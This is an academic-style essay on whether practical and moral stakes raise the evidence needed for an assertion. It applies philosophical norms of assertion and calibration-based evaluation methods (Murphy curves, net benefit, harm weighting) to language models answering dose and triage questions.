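
Jeffrey's advice to report probabilities is hard to follow in a chat. Someone who asks for the daily limit of paracetamol usually gets a flat statement such as "The limit is 4 grams", with no probability attached. A model that answers this way needs a standard for when it may assert a claim outright. The question is whether that standard rises when a mistake could injure someone.

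### Norms of assertion

In philosophy, a norm of assertion is a rule about when someone may properly assert something. The best-known one, which Timothy Williamson defended in *Knowledge and Its Limits* (2000), is to assert only what you know. One piece of evidence for this norm is that people challenge an assertion by asking "How do you know?" Another is that "It's raining, but I don't know that it's raining" sounds absurd, although both halves could be true.

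Williamson also appeals to lotteries. Suppose a draw has a million tickets and one winner, and nobody has announced the result. The probability that your ticket lost is 99.9999%, yet a friend who told you "Your ticket lost" would be claiming too much, and could only say that it almost certainly lost. If this is right, no probability short of certainty is enough by itself to justify an assertion. An evaluation that rewards answers above a confidence threshold, such as 90%, therefore applies a different standard from Williamson's, however high the threshold is.

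Other philosophers think assertion requires less than knowledge. Matthew Weiner (2005) proposed that speakers should assert only what is true. Igor Douven (2006) and Jennifer Lackey (2007) require only that the claim be reasonable to believe. Lackey's example is a creationist teacher who tells her class that humans evolved because she recognises that the evidence supports it, though she can't bring herself to believe it. She doesn't know it, since knowing requires believing, but she seems to do nothing wrong by telling the class.

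These norms give different results for the invented answers. If the model had good evidence for its 95% belief that *Vertigo* came out in 1956, it met Lackey's standard but broke Weiner's and Williamson's, because the date was wrong. Its claim that the paracetamol limit is 8 grams, which it held with 60% confidence, probably broke all three.

Stakes can't affect whether a claim is true, so they make no difference to Weiner's norm. They could matter to the other two norms, because how much evidence someone needs to know something, or to believe it reasonably, might depend on what happens if the claim is false.

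### The bank cases

The usual argument that higher stakes raise the evidence an assertion needs starts with two stories that Keith DeRose published in 1992. A man and his wife drive to the bank on a Friday to deposit their pay and find long queues. He suggests coming back on Saturday, because the bank was open when he went on a Saturday two weeks ago. In one story little depends on the deposit, and he says he knows the bank will be open. In the other, they have written a large cheque that will bounce unless the money is in the account by Monday. His wife points out that banks change their hours, and he admits that he doesn't know and had better go in and check.

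DeRose thinks both statements are true. On his view, contextualism, the word "know" requires more evidence in some conversations than in others, much as "tall" requires more height in a conversation about basketball players.

Jason Stanley argues in *Knowledge and Practical Interests* (2005) that practical stakes can affect whether a person knows something, a view called pragmatic encroachment. In his version of the bank example, Hannah has the same evidence in both stories, and the bank will in fact be open. Stanley holds that she knows it will be open when little is at stake, but not when a lot is.

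Jeremy Fantl and Matthew McGrath support the same conclusion with an argument about action. If Hannah knows that the bank will be open, she can rely on that when she decides what to do, so she should go home, because queuing would gain her nothing. But suppose there is a 5% chance that the bank will be closed, queuing is a loss of 1 unit, and a bounced cheque is a loss of 100. Going home then has an expected loss of 5, so she should queue, and therefore she doesn't know that the bank will be open. If missing the deposit is a loss of only 2 units, going home has an expected loss of 0.1, so she should go home and may still know.

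The argument doesn't transfer directly to a language model. In Stanley's theory, the stakes that matter are those of the person whose knowledge is in question, and a chatbot has no comparable stakes. When it answers a question about a dose, the patient bears the risk.

### When the risk falls on someone else

Moral encroachment is the view that moral stakes, including risks to other people, can raise the evidence that a belief needs. Much of the discussion concerns beliefs based on statistics about race. In 1995, the historian John Hope Franklin hosted a dinner at his club in Washington. A woman took him for an attendant because he was Black and asked him to fetch her coat. If nearly all the Black men in the building that night had been staff, her belief would have been probable on her evidence, but it still seems that she shouldn't have held it.

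Rima Basu argues that some beliefs can themselves wrong the people they are about, and that holding them therefore requires more evidence. Sarah Moss (2018), in *Moral Encroachment*, argues more generally that the moral features of an opinion can affect whether it is justified or counts as knowledge. Renée Jorgensen Bolinger (2020) focuses on accepting a claim, which means treating it as settled and acting on it. On her account, the more it would wrong others to rely on the claim if it were false, the more evidence someone needs before accepting it.

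Bolinger's version of moral encroachment is the easiest to apply to drug doses. A false belief about paracetamol doesn't insult anyone, so Basu's reason doesn't apply, but it can hurt a patient who relies on it. If this version is right, the same evidence could be enough for a model to state a dose to a pub quiz team but not to a patient.

It would not entitle the model to report a different probability. These arguments are mostly about accepting or asserting a claim outright, and a model that is 85% sure can say "85%" to both. (Moss also holds that probabilistic opinions can be knowledge, so on her view stakes might affect whether the model may assert even "85%". They still wouldn't make 60% the honest figure.)

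### The purist reply

Purists hold that whether someone knows a claim is true depends only on factors connected with its truth, such as evidence and reliability. On their view, stakes affect what it is wise to do or say with that knowledge.

Jessica Brown (2008) gives the example of a surgeon who saw a patient in the morning and decided to remove the left kidney. That afternoon, with the patient already under anaesthetic, she stops to read the notes. A student asks whether she doesn't already know which kidney it is. A nurse replies that of course she knows, but she shouldn't operate without checking, given what would happen if she removed the wrong one. The nurse's answer sounds sensible. If it is, someone can know something and still not be entitled to act on it, and Fantl and McGrath's argument fails at its first step.

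Encroachment also has strange consequences. Suppose Hannah is outside the bank when her landlord phones to say he won't cash the cheque until next month. On Stanley's view, she may now know that the bank opens on Saturdays, although the landlord told her nothing about its hours.

But purists also have to explain why "I know the bank will be open, but I'd better queue in case it isn't" sounds close to a contradiction, when on their view it could be both true and good advice. The disagreement is about whether knowing something always entitles a person to act on it. Hannah's remark suggests that it does, but Brown's surgeon seems to be a counterexample.

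Williamson's account of assertion shows how a purist can treat stakes. Someone who shouts "That's your train!" to a friend with seconds to catch it, while thinking it only probable, breaks the knowledge norm. Williamson says the shout may still be right, because other norms can override the norm of assertion. High stakes here favour speaking with too little evidence. When a dose could be dangerous, they favour silence, or at least a hedge, even if the speaker has enough evidence.

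### What people say about the bank

Stanley and DeRose both claimed that ordinary speakers would share their judgments about the bank. In *Nothing at Stake in Knowledge*, Rose, Machery and colleagues tested this on 4,504 people at 19 sites in 15 countries. Each person read either a low-stakes or a high-stakes story in their own language. In both versions, Bob says "I know" the bank will be open, based on a visit two weeks earlier, and readers are told that he is right.

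Participants first said whether it was very important to deposit the money, as a check that they had noticed the stakes. The analysis kept the 3,530 who answered correctly. Participants then said whether Bob's statement was true. Readers sometimes adopt a character's point of view, so they finally chose between "Bob knows" and "Bob thinks he knows, but doesn't actually know".

| Judgment | Low stakes | High stakes |
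|---|---|---|
| Bob's statement "I know the bank will be open" is true | 85% | 82% |
| Bob knows, rather than only thinking he knows | 63% | 58% |

Both differences are statistically significant, as small differences often are in a sample this large, but they are much smaller than the switch from knowledge to ignorance that the philosophers had described. The second question is the better test because about 60% said that Bob knows, which left plenty of room for that share to rise or fall.

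The difference was significant on the first question at three sites, in Spain, the UK and Japan, and on the second at two others, in Germany and the USA. Nineteen tests at the 5% level should produce about one false positive, and no site had a significant difference on both questions, so these results are poor evidence of a cultural difference.

Experiments that ask a different question have found larger effects. In 2012, Ángel Pinillos described a student called Peter who is checking an essay for typing errors, and asked how many times Peter has to proofread it before he knows there are none. The median answer was 2 when little depended on the essay and 5 when a lot did. Rose and colleagues reply that the effect has nothing to do with knowledge. The effect remained when Wesley Buckwalter and Jonathan Schaffer replaced "knows" with "believes", "guesses" or "hopes", so it probably comes from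 the words "has to". Pinillos nevertheless lists his experiment in *Bank Cases, Stakes and Normative Facts* as part of the evidence that practical factors affect knowledge attributions.

Whether studies find an effect of stakes tends to vary with their method. *A puzzle about knowledge ascriptions*, which describes a study of 17 populations, reports that earlier work rarely found an effect when the story fixed the evidence but consistently found one when participants said how much evidence someone should collect. *The Stakes Effect* calls the experimental data "inconclusive at best".

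The fixed-evidence result counts against the claim that most people understand "know" as Stanley and DeRose do. It doesn't affect Fantl and McGrath's argument, which relies on a principle about action, and Rose and colleagues accept that their findings have little bearing on theories that don't try to explain everyday usage. Purists and encroachers can both accept the evidence-seeking result, because they can agree that Peter should proofread more often when the essay matters, just as a model should look up a dose before giving it to a patient.

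If most people credit someone with knowledge regardless of how much is at stake, they may not expect a speaker to apply a stricter standard when the subject is serious. A patient who reads "The limit is 4 grams" then can't tell whether the model required 50% confidence or 99% before stating it without a hedge.

### One reply, two diagnoses

In the earlier example of the quiz player and the patient who has already taken 6 grams of paracetamol, the model is 85% sure that the limit is 4 grams. The threshold for answering is 50% for the quiz player (penalty of 1) and 90% for the patient (penalty of 9).

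Someone who thinks that stakes raise the standard for assertion can treat these thresholds as the standard. On this view, the model has enough evidence to tell the quiz player "4 grams" but not enough to tell the patient. A purist needs one standard for both. If that standard is 80%, which corresponds to a penalty of 4, the model has enough evidence to tell either of them, and the purist adds a separate penalty of 5 for exposing a patient to a wrong answer.

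| Expected score for a flat "4 grams" | Quiz player | Patient |
|---|---|---|
| Stakes set the standard | 0.85 - 0.15 × 1 = 0.70 | 0.85 - 0.15 × 9 = -0.50 |
| Fixed standard | 0.85 - 0.15 × 4 = 0.25 | 0.85 - 0.15 × 4 = 0.25 |
| Separate penalty for lack of care | 0 | -0.15 × 5 = -0.75 |
| Fixed standard and care together | 0.25 | -0.50 |

Abstaining scores zero, so under both views the model should answer the quiz player but not give the patient the flat answer. The total for the patient is the same under both. Under either view, it would be acceptable to tell the patient, "I think it's 4 grams, but I'm not certain, and you've already taken 6, so call a poison centre now."

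If the model tells the patient without hedging, the first view counts this as an epistemic failure because the model lacked enough evidence for the assertion, while the second holds that it had enough evidence but was careless with the patient's health. The score can't be used to decide between these descriptions, because a single penalty of 9 equals penalties of 4 and 5 added together.

The agreement depends on where the purist sets the fixed standard. At 95%, the penalty would be 19 and an unhedged answer to the quiz player would have an expected score of -2, so the model would have to hedge in the pub as well, although nobody there is at risk. A purist who accepts what Williamson says about lotteries can't use any percentage as the whole standard, since knowing depends on more than probability.

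The choice between these views also affects how to interpret a difference in harm-weighted scores. On either view, the identical copies of a model in the quiz app and the pharmacy app are equally truthful. But if higher stakes raise the standard for assertion, their scores can reflect an epistemic difference, because only the copy in the quiz app had enough evidence for what it said. For a purist, the scores reflect only a difference in care, and an evaluator should label it that way.

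Neither scoring scheme detects every careless assertion. The limit is 4 grams, so the flat reply to the patient would earn its point under both schemes, even though on either view the model shouldn't have given it. A score based only on correctness detects this failure only on average over many questions, not in a single case.

### What developers ask for

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish documents that describe how they want their models to behave. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) combines fixed rules with defaults that developers and users can override. Its first version, from May 2024, roughly ranked outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer.

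The ranking has no numbers, and different numbers lead to different behaviour. The next table uses invented numbers for the two people asking about paracetamol, keeping the order the same, and shows the expected score of each reply at 85% belief.

| Reply | Quiz: if right, if wrong | Quiz: expected | Patient: if right, if wrong | Patient: expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "4 grams" | 1, -2 | 0.55 | 1, -6 | -0.05 |
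| "Probably 4 grams" | 0.8, -1 | 0.53 | 0.8, -3 | 0.23 |
| "I don't know" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The flat answer is best for the quiz player by a small margin, while the hedged answer is best for the patient. A single ranking of the outcomes can therefore allow for stakes, but only if someone widens the gaps between them when an error could hurt somebody.

By 2025, the Model Spec told models to consider what could happen to a user who relied on a wrong answer, and to express uncertainty more explicitly when the consequences could be serious. This advice appeared in the guidance on uncertainty, where someone who thinks higher stakes raise the standard for assertion would put it. A purist, who denies this, could follow the same advice as a rule of care.

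OpenAI has since revised the document twice. The August 2026 version added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits", according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*. The version of 29 October 2026 groups everything under five values and lists harm minimization separately from honesty and transparency. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that it asks models to be open about what they know and don't know. The new headings may not reflect a change in approach, although they look purist. OpenAI says the five values were already in the document, according to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026), and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, finds the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and practice. He also points out that the five values often conflict.

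Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, released in January 2026, comes closer to taking a side. It asks Claude to sincerely assert only what it believes to be true, which is a weaker requirement than Williamson's. It separately asks Claude to be calibrated, which means basing its uncertainty on evidence and sound reasoning and conveying exactly as much confidence as it has. Neither requirement mentions stakes, so a model that followed both would express the same confidence to the quiz player and the patient.

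The constitution says that Claude isn't being deceptive if it explains what a tarot card means without discussing whether tarot works, since the context makes the framework clear. It then says that Claude should be more careful with subjects like alternative medicine, but that this care generally comes from its "harm-avoidance principles more than its honesty principles". The passage is about answering within a framework, so it doesn't settle what the model should do when it is unsure of a dose. Still, it largely separates caution about harm from honesty, as a purist would. The section on avoiding harm lists the probability, severity and breadth of a harm among the things to weigh, and the definition of calibration includes none of these.

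Anthropic's rules for businesses also require more caution when the stakes are higher. According to Clubic's *Claude ne veut plus que vous lui parliez mal*, businesses that use Claude to make recommendations about someone's health or finances must tell that person an AI was involved and ensure that a qualified person can review the recommendations. These requirements apply however good the model's evidence is.

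## Reporting accuracy and harm together

An evaluator has to decide what to publish, whether caution about dangerous claims is part of honesty or a separate duty. Suppose a model makes 110 claims and states 90% confidence in each. Of the 100 harmless claims, such as film dates, 95 are true. Of the 10 dangerous ones, such as drug doses, 4 are true. The model looks perfectly calibrated overall because 99 of the 110 claims, or 90%, are true, even though most of the dangerous ones are false.

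### Weighted, separate and paired results

If the evaluator gives each dangerous claim a weight of 10, the weighted share of true claims is (95 + 40)/(100 + 100), or 67.5%. This is well below the unweighted 90%, so readers can see that something is wrong, but they can't tell what. A model that got 65 of the harmless claims and 7 of the dangerous ones right would also score 67.5%. A hospital would probably prefer the second model and a film magazine the first.

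Reporting the two groups separately, as 95% and 40%, shows the same failure without requiring anyone to decide how many wrong film dates are as bad as one wrong dose. Someone still has to sort the claims into groups, but people can agree that a wrong dose is dangerous without agreeing on how dangerous it is.

The drawback is that the dangerous group may be small. With 4 true claims out of 10, the 95% confidence interval for the model's accuracy about doses runs from roughly 17% to 69%. Even the top of that range is far below 90%, so the overconfidence is unlikely to be due to chance. But ten claims are too few to distinguish a model that gets 40% of doses right from one that gets 60% right.

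Pooling different models can mislead in the same way as pooling different claims. Khanmohammadi and colleagues also calculated what share of answers about medical images a hospital could accept without review, with a statistical guarantee that no more than 20% of them would be wrong. On the SLAKE questions, using confidence estimates that involved no training on medical data, the best result for five models pooled together was 11.5%, compared with about half for each of the three most accurate models alone.

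Another option is to publish an accuracy score beside a harm score. For the 110 claims, these could be 90% accuracy and 5.5 dangerous falsehoods per 100 claims. A separate harm score can also include harms that don't involve a false claim, such as giving a violent man his ex-partner's real address or saying nothing in an emergency. However, the rate of dangerous falsehoods depends on the mix of questions. If the test had half as many dose questions, the rate would fall by almost half even if the model was no more reliable about doses.

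Reporting honesty instead of accuracy alongside harm would hide the calibration problem. If the model really was 90% sure of every claim, it was perfectly honest, and its honesty score would not reflect its misplaced confidence in its claims about doses.

### Reading a Murphy curve

A Murphy diagram plots the average threshold loss at every cut-off c, so readers can choose how to weigh false positives against false negatives. Dimitriadis and colleagues double the loss, so the curve's height at 0.5 equals the share of errors and the area under the curve equals the Brier loss.

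The model in the example always gives 90% confidence, so a user with a cut-off c below 0.9 acts on every claim and loses 2c for each false one. A user with a higher cut-off acts on none and loses 2(1 - c) for each true one. The table gives the average loss per claim, and its last column shows what a user would lose by ignoring all the model's claims about doses.

| Cut-off | All claims | Harmless | Dangerous | Dangerous, ignoring the model |
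|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.36 | 0.56 |
| 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 0.80 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.96 | 0.16 |
| 0.95 | 0.09 | 0.095 | 0.04 | 0.04 |

To read the diagram, a user first works out her own cut-off. A nurse who thinks that acting on a false dose is four times as harmful as ignoring a true one has a cut-off of 0.8. Her average loss is 0.96 if she follows the model's stated confidence about doses and 0.16 if she ignores it. Any user with a cut-off between 0.4 and 0.9 would do better to ignore these claims. The loss is small at a cut-off of 0.95 only because a user that cautious doesn't act on any of the claims.

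The column for all claims doesn't show this. A model that was right about 90 of the harmless claims and 9 of the dangerous ones would have the same curve. Readers can use a Murphy diagram to choose how bad it is to act on a falsehood compared with ignoring a truth, but they can't use it to give a claim about a dose more weight than a claim about a film's date. The evaluator therefore has to draw a separate curve for each level of harm.

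Murphy curves also show how much a model could improve by restating its confidence. *Evaluating utility of clinical prediction models* (Millard, Sperrin and colleagues, 2025) calls this graph the Brier curve, as computer scientists do, and compares it with a lower curve that shows the smallest loss any choice of threshold could achieve. The area between the two curves is the loss from poor calibration. For the dangerous claims, the Brier loss is 0.49, and it would be 0.24 if the model had stated 40% confidence instead of 90%. Recalibration could therefore remove about half the loss, but to remove the rest, the model would have to tell true doses from false ones.

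If two models' curves cross, which model is better depends on the user. In the solar-flare comparison by Dimitriadis and colleagues, the forecast from Trinity College Dublin has the lower loss at cut-offs up to about 0.3, and the Korean one has the lower loss above 0.5. The Dublin forecast is therefore better for someone who can easily take precautions and would suffer badly from an unexpected flare, even though the Korean one has the better Brier score. If false alarms would be very disruptive, the Korean forecast is the better choice.

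### Net benefit

Medical researchers more often use decision curve analysis, which Andrew Vickers and Elena Elkin introduced in 2006. It plots a quantity called net benefit against the cut-off. For a model's claims, this is

net benefit = (true claims acted on)/n - [c/(1 - c)] × (false claims acted on)/n,

where n is the number of claims. The factor c/(1 - c) is the number of true claims a user must gain to make up for acting on one false one. At a cut-off of 0.8 it is 4, so the 110 claims have a net benefit of 0.9 - 4 × 0.1, or 0.5. This is as good as getting 50 true claims and no false ones from every 100. For the dangerous claims alone, net benefit is 0.4 - 4 × 0.6, or -2.0, while ignoring them all gives zero.

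*A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) explains the method with a hypothetical study of men whose blood test suggests possible prostate cancer. One in ten of the men has a dangerous cancer. A second test detects 40% of these cancers and wrongly flags 10% of the other men. The table uses the formula above to compare a biopsy for every man with a biopsy only for those whose second test is positive.

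| Cut-off | Net benefit, biopsy for everyone | Net benefit, biopsy after a positive test |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.053 | 0.035 |
| 10% | 0 | 0.030 |
| 20% | -0.125 | 0.018 |

The two curves cross at a cut-off of about 7%. A man with young children who would accept a biopsy at a 5% risk of dangerous cancer should have one straight away, while a man who wants at least a 10% risk should take the second test first. Vickers and colleagues suggest labelling the horizontal axis "preference", because it represents what a patient and doctor want, not how good the test is. They stop the graph at 20% because they think nobody could reasonably demand a higher risk before accepting a biopsy.

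Vickers and colleagues say that someone choosing between two options should take the one with the higher expected benefit, even if the difference isn't statistically significant. This is sensible advice for a patient who has to decide today, but an evaluator with only ten dose questions can write more questions. They agree that confidence intervals can help decide whether further research is needed.

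Net benefit and threshold loss contain the same information at any single cut-off. Zhu and colleagues give the relationship, using the loss before doubling:

threshold loss = (1 - c) × (share of claims that are true - net benefit).

At any single cut-off, the model with the higher net benefit therefore has the lower loss. Averages over several cut-offs can rank the models differently, because the factor 1 - c changes with the cut-off. Suppose model X's net benefit is 0.10 higher than model Y's at a cut-off of 0.9 and 0.05 lower at 0.5. X then has the higher average net benefit. But X's threshold loss is only 0.01 lower than Y's at 0.9 and is 0.025 higher at 0.5, so Y has the lower average loss.

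The reason is that net benefit assigns a value of 1 to acting on a true claim for every user, while the cost of acting on a false one grows without limit as c approaches 1. Threshold loss instead keeps the sum of the two costs fixed. Some researchers nevertheless publish a total of net benefit across a range of cut-offs, as *Integrating Clinical Priorities into the Technical Validation of Machine Learning Classifiers* (2026) does for opioid misuse screening tools. Millard and colleagues warn that such totals are valid only under specific assumptions about how costs vary between users.

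### Averaging over plausible users

A curve is most useful to a reader with one cut-off in mind, but an evaluator often has to serve a group whose members need different cut-offs. Zhu and colleagues give the example of cancer surgery, where the right cut-off might be 10% for younger patients, who have more to gain, and 20% for older ones. The Brier score includes these cut-offs, but also many that no doctor would use.

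Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025), in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, average only over a range that experts consider plausible, from a to b. They first clip each stated confidence to the range, so that anything below a becomes a and anything above b becomes b. With y = 1 for a true claim and y = 0 for a false one, the average loss is

[mean of (y - clip(r))² - mean of (y - clip(y))²]/(b - a).

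This is the average height of the Murphy curve between a and b, on the doubled scale. (The paper defines the loss without the doubling, so its formula is too large by a factor of 2, which doesn't affect any ranking.)

Suppose users of the dose claims have cut-offs between 0.8 and 0.95, so they consider a false dose 4 to 19 times as harmful as a missed true one. For a false claim stated at 90%, the difference between the squares is 0.81 - 0.64, or 0.17. For a true one, it is 0.01 - 0.0025, or 0.0075. With six false claims and four true ones, the average loss is 0.105/0.15, or 0.70, compared with 0.10 for users who ignored the model.

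Reporting its honest confidence is still a best strategy for a model under this score, but not the only one. Clipping gives 96% and 100% the same score, so a model is not penalized for exaggerating within that range. An evaluator who wants to discourage this can also publish the ordinary Brier score.

Flores and colleagues use the example of tamoxifen, a drug that doctors give to women at high risk of breast cancer. Guidelines suggest different risk cut-offs for treatment, from 1.66% to 3%. At a 2% cut-off, a missed cancer counts as 49 times as bad as an unnecessary treatment. The researchers compared four prediction models, one of which they had trained with a 2% threshold in mind.

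| Model | Brier score, all cut-offs | Average loss, 1.66% to 3% |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, without breast density | 0.0263 | 0.000662 |
| Logistic regression, with breast density | 0.0263 | 0.000662 |
| XGBoost, a method based on decision trees | 0.0263 | 0.000662 |
| XGBoost, trained for a 2% threshold | 0.0415 | 0.000545 |

The last model has the worst Brier score but is the best for the decision doctors face. Small changes to the ends of the range don't affect the ranking. But the model would be a poor choice for any decision with a much higher cut-off.

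A bounded range can also describe uncertainty about the claims instead of the users. In *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities*, Flores and colleagues fix the cost ratio and vary how common the predicted condition might be where people use the model. The same method applies to a language model's claims if the share that is true differs between a test and ordinary use. A stated confidence of 90% means odds of 9 to 1. If half the test claims were true but only one in ten is true in use, the odds fall by a factor of nine, to 1 to 1, and the confidence should be 50%. Flores and colleagues adjust predictions this way for each share in the range, calculate the net benefit, and average the results. They space the shares evenly in log-odds, so a range from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000 is centred near 1 in 1,000.

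Flores and colleagues illustrate the method with predictions of which intensive-care patients would die in hospital. The predictions distinguished deaths from survivals better for African American patients than for white patients. But at equal death rates, decisions based on them were consistently less accurate for African American patients, because the stated probabilities were badly miscalibrated for that group. A ranking measure alone would have suggested that the decisions were more accurate for African American patients. Flores and colleagues caution that their public sample contained too few African American patients to generalise from.

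### An emergency triage test

A language model can also make a recommendation without showing how it weighed the possible errors. Ramaswamy and colleagues (2026) tested ChatGPT Health, a consumer service, on written descriptions of patients. It recommended an emergency department for only 48% of patients with a clear emergency and about 10% of those without one. These figures can't show whether the model failed to recognise emergencies or recognised them but was too reluctant to recommend going to hospital.

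Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, separated the two explanations. They asked six models, each at three levels of reasoning, for the probability that a patient needed emergency care. In separate conversations, they asked for a recommendation. Some of these prompts didn't say how serious a missed emergency was compared with an unnecessary visit. The others gave one of seven ratios, ranging from 100 times as serious to a hundredth as serious. If a missed emergency is 10 times as serious, a model should recommend emergency care for anyone whose probability of needing it is above 1 in 11.

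GPT-5-mini, reportedly the model behind the service, was good at ranking patients by risk. When the prompt said a missed emergency was 5 or 10 times as bad as an unnecessary referral, the share of emergencies it sent to hospital rose by roughly 50%, without more unnecessary referrals. When the prompt gave no ratio, the models behaved as if they were using quite different ones, and the implied ratio also changed with the level of reasoning. Yamin and colleagues therefore recommend that evaluators publish the whole trade-off between missed emergencies and unnecessary referrals, and test whether a model achieves the balance a user asks for.

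GPT-5.4 followed the stated ratios closely, Claude Fable 5 adjusted in the right direction but not far enough, and GPT-5-mini hardly adjusted with its reasoning turned off. The models still responded better than Wang and colleagues found when they varied the penalty for a wrong answer, although here the models had to choose between two recommendations and couldn't abstain.

The evidence about clear emergencies is thin. The main analysis has 64 cases, but each description appears in 16 versions, so there were apparently only four different emergencies. A larger set, which also counts less certain cases as emergencies, gives a similar but weaker result. The implied costs also don't fully explain ChatGPT Health's performance. At the same rate of unnecessary referrals, it found fewer emergencies than GPT-5-mini's probabilities would have allowed. Yamin and colleagues couldn't test the service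 itself because the version in the original study is no longer available.

Their graph is a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve rather than a Murphy diagram. It shows the share of emergencies caught at each rate of false alarms. The curve depends only on how a model ranks patients, so poor calibration doesn't affect it, and most of these models were poorly calibrated. A doctor who applied the 1 in 11 rule directly to the models' stated probabilities could do much worse than the curve suggests, a loss that a Murphy diagram would include.

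### When someone needs a single number

Publishing separate results for accuracy and harm isn't enough when the scores are used for training. A training algorithm requires a single reward for each response, so the developer has to combine the two before training starts. The safest way is to use question weights or weighted cut-offs, because a model still gets its best expected score by reporting its honest confidence.

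A hospital buying a system, or a developer deciding whether to release one, can put off choosing weights for longer. The hospital can first reject any system that does worse than a rival at every cut-off and every level of harm, which requires no weights. It can then set a minimum for each level, for example that at least 95% of claims about doses must be true. Ten extra correct film dates make up for one wrong dose in the weighted total, but no number of them can help a system meet the minimum for doses. The minimum is a value judgment too, but it's easier to discuss with a pharmacist than a weight of 10.

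If several systems pass, the hospital may still want a weighted total to choose between them. The evaluator should then also publish the results under other weights, as the next table does for the two models that tied at 67.5%.

| Weight on dangerous claims | Model A: 95 harmless and 4 dangerous claims true | Model B: 65 harmless and 7 dangerous claims true |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (unweighted) | 90.0% | 65.5% |
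| 5 | 76.7% | 66.7% |
| 10 | 67.5% | 67.5% |
| 20 | 58.3% | 68.3% |

A scores higher than B at weights below 10, the break-even weight, and lower at weights above it. If a report publishes the break-even weight, readers don't have to choose an exact weight. They only have to decide whether a wrong dose is more or less than ten times as bad as a wrong film date. The break-even weight is uncertain when there are few dangerous claims. One more correct dose from A would have raised it to 15.

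The unweighted row matters even to readers who favour a high weight, because it shows that A makes far fewer errors overall and that B's lead at a weight of 20 comes entirely from three doses.

The evaluator should also say who chose the weights and whether they did so before seeing the results. A company selling A could choose a weight of 5, a company selling B could choose 20, and each could defend its choice. *A reproducible open-data framework for interpretable breast cancer diagnosis and cytopathology education* (2026) is a useful precedent, although it tests a classifier of breast cell samples rather than a language model. Its researchers decided in advance to interpret cut-offs from 0.05 to 0.30, and they explain that these treat a missed cancer as between 19 and 2.3 times as bad as an unnecessary referral. Their graph continues to 0.95, so readers with other priorities can see how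 the results would change.

When different people rate the harms and turn the ratings into weights, a report should identify both groups. In NOHARM, physicians rated the harms and the researchers turned those ratings into weights. A reader who knows only that physicians took part could easily assume that they chose the weights too.
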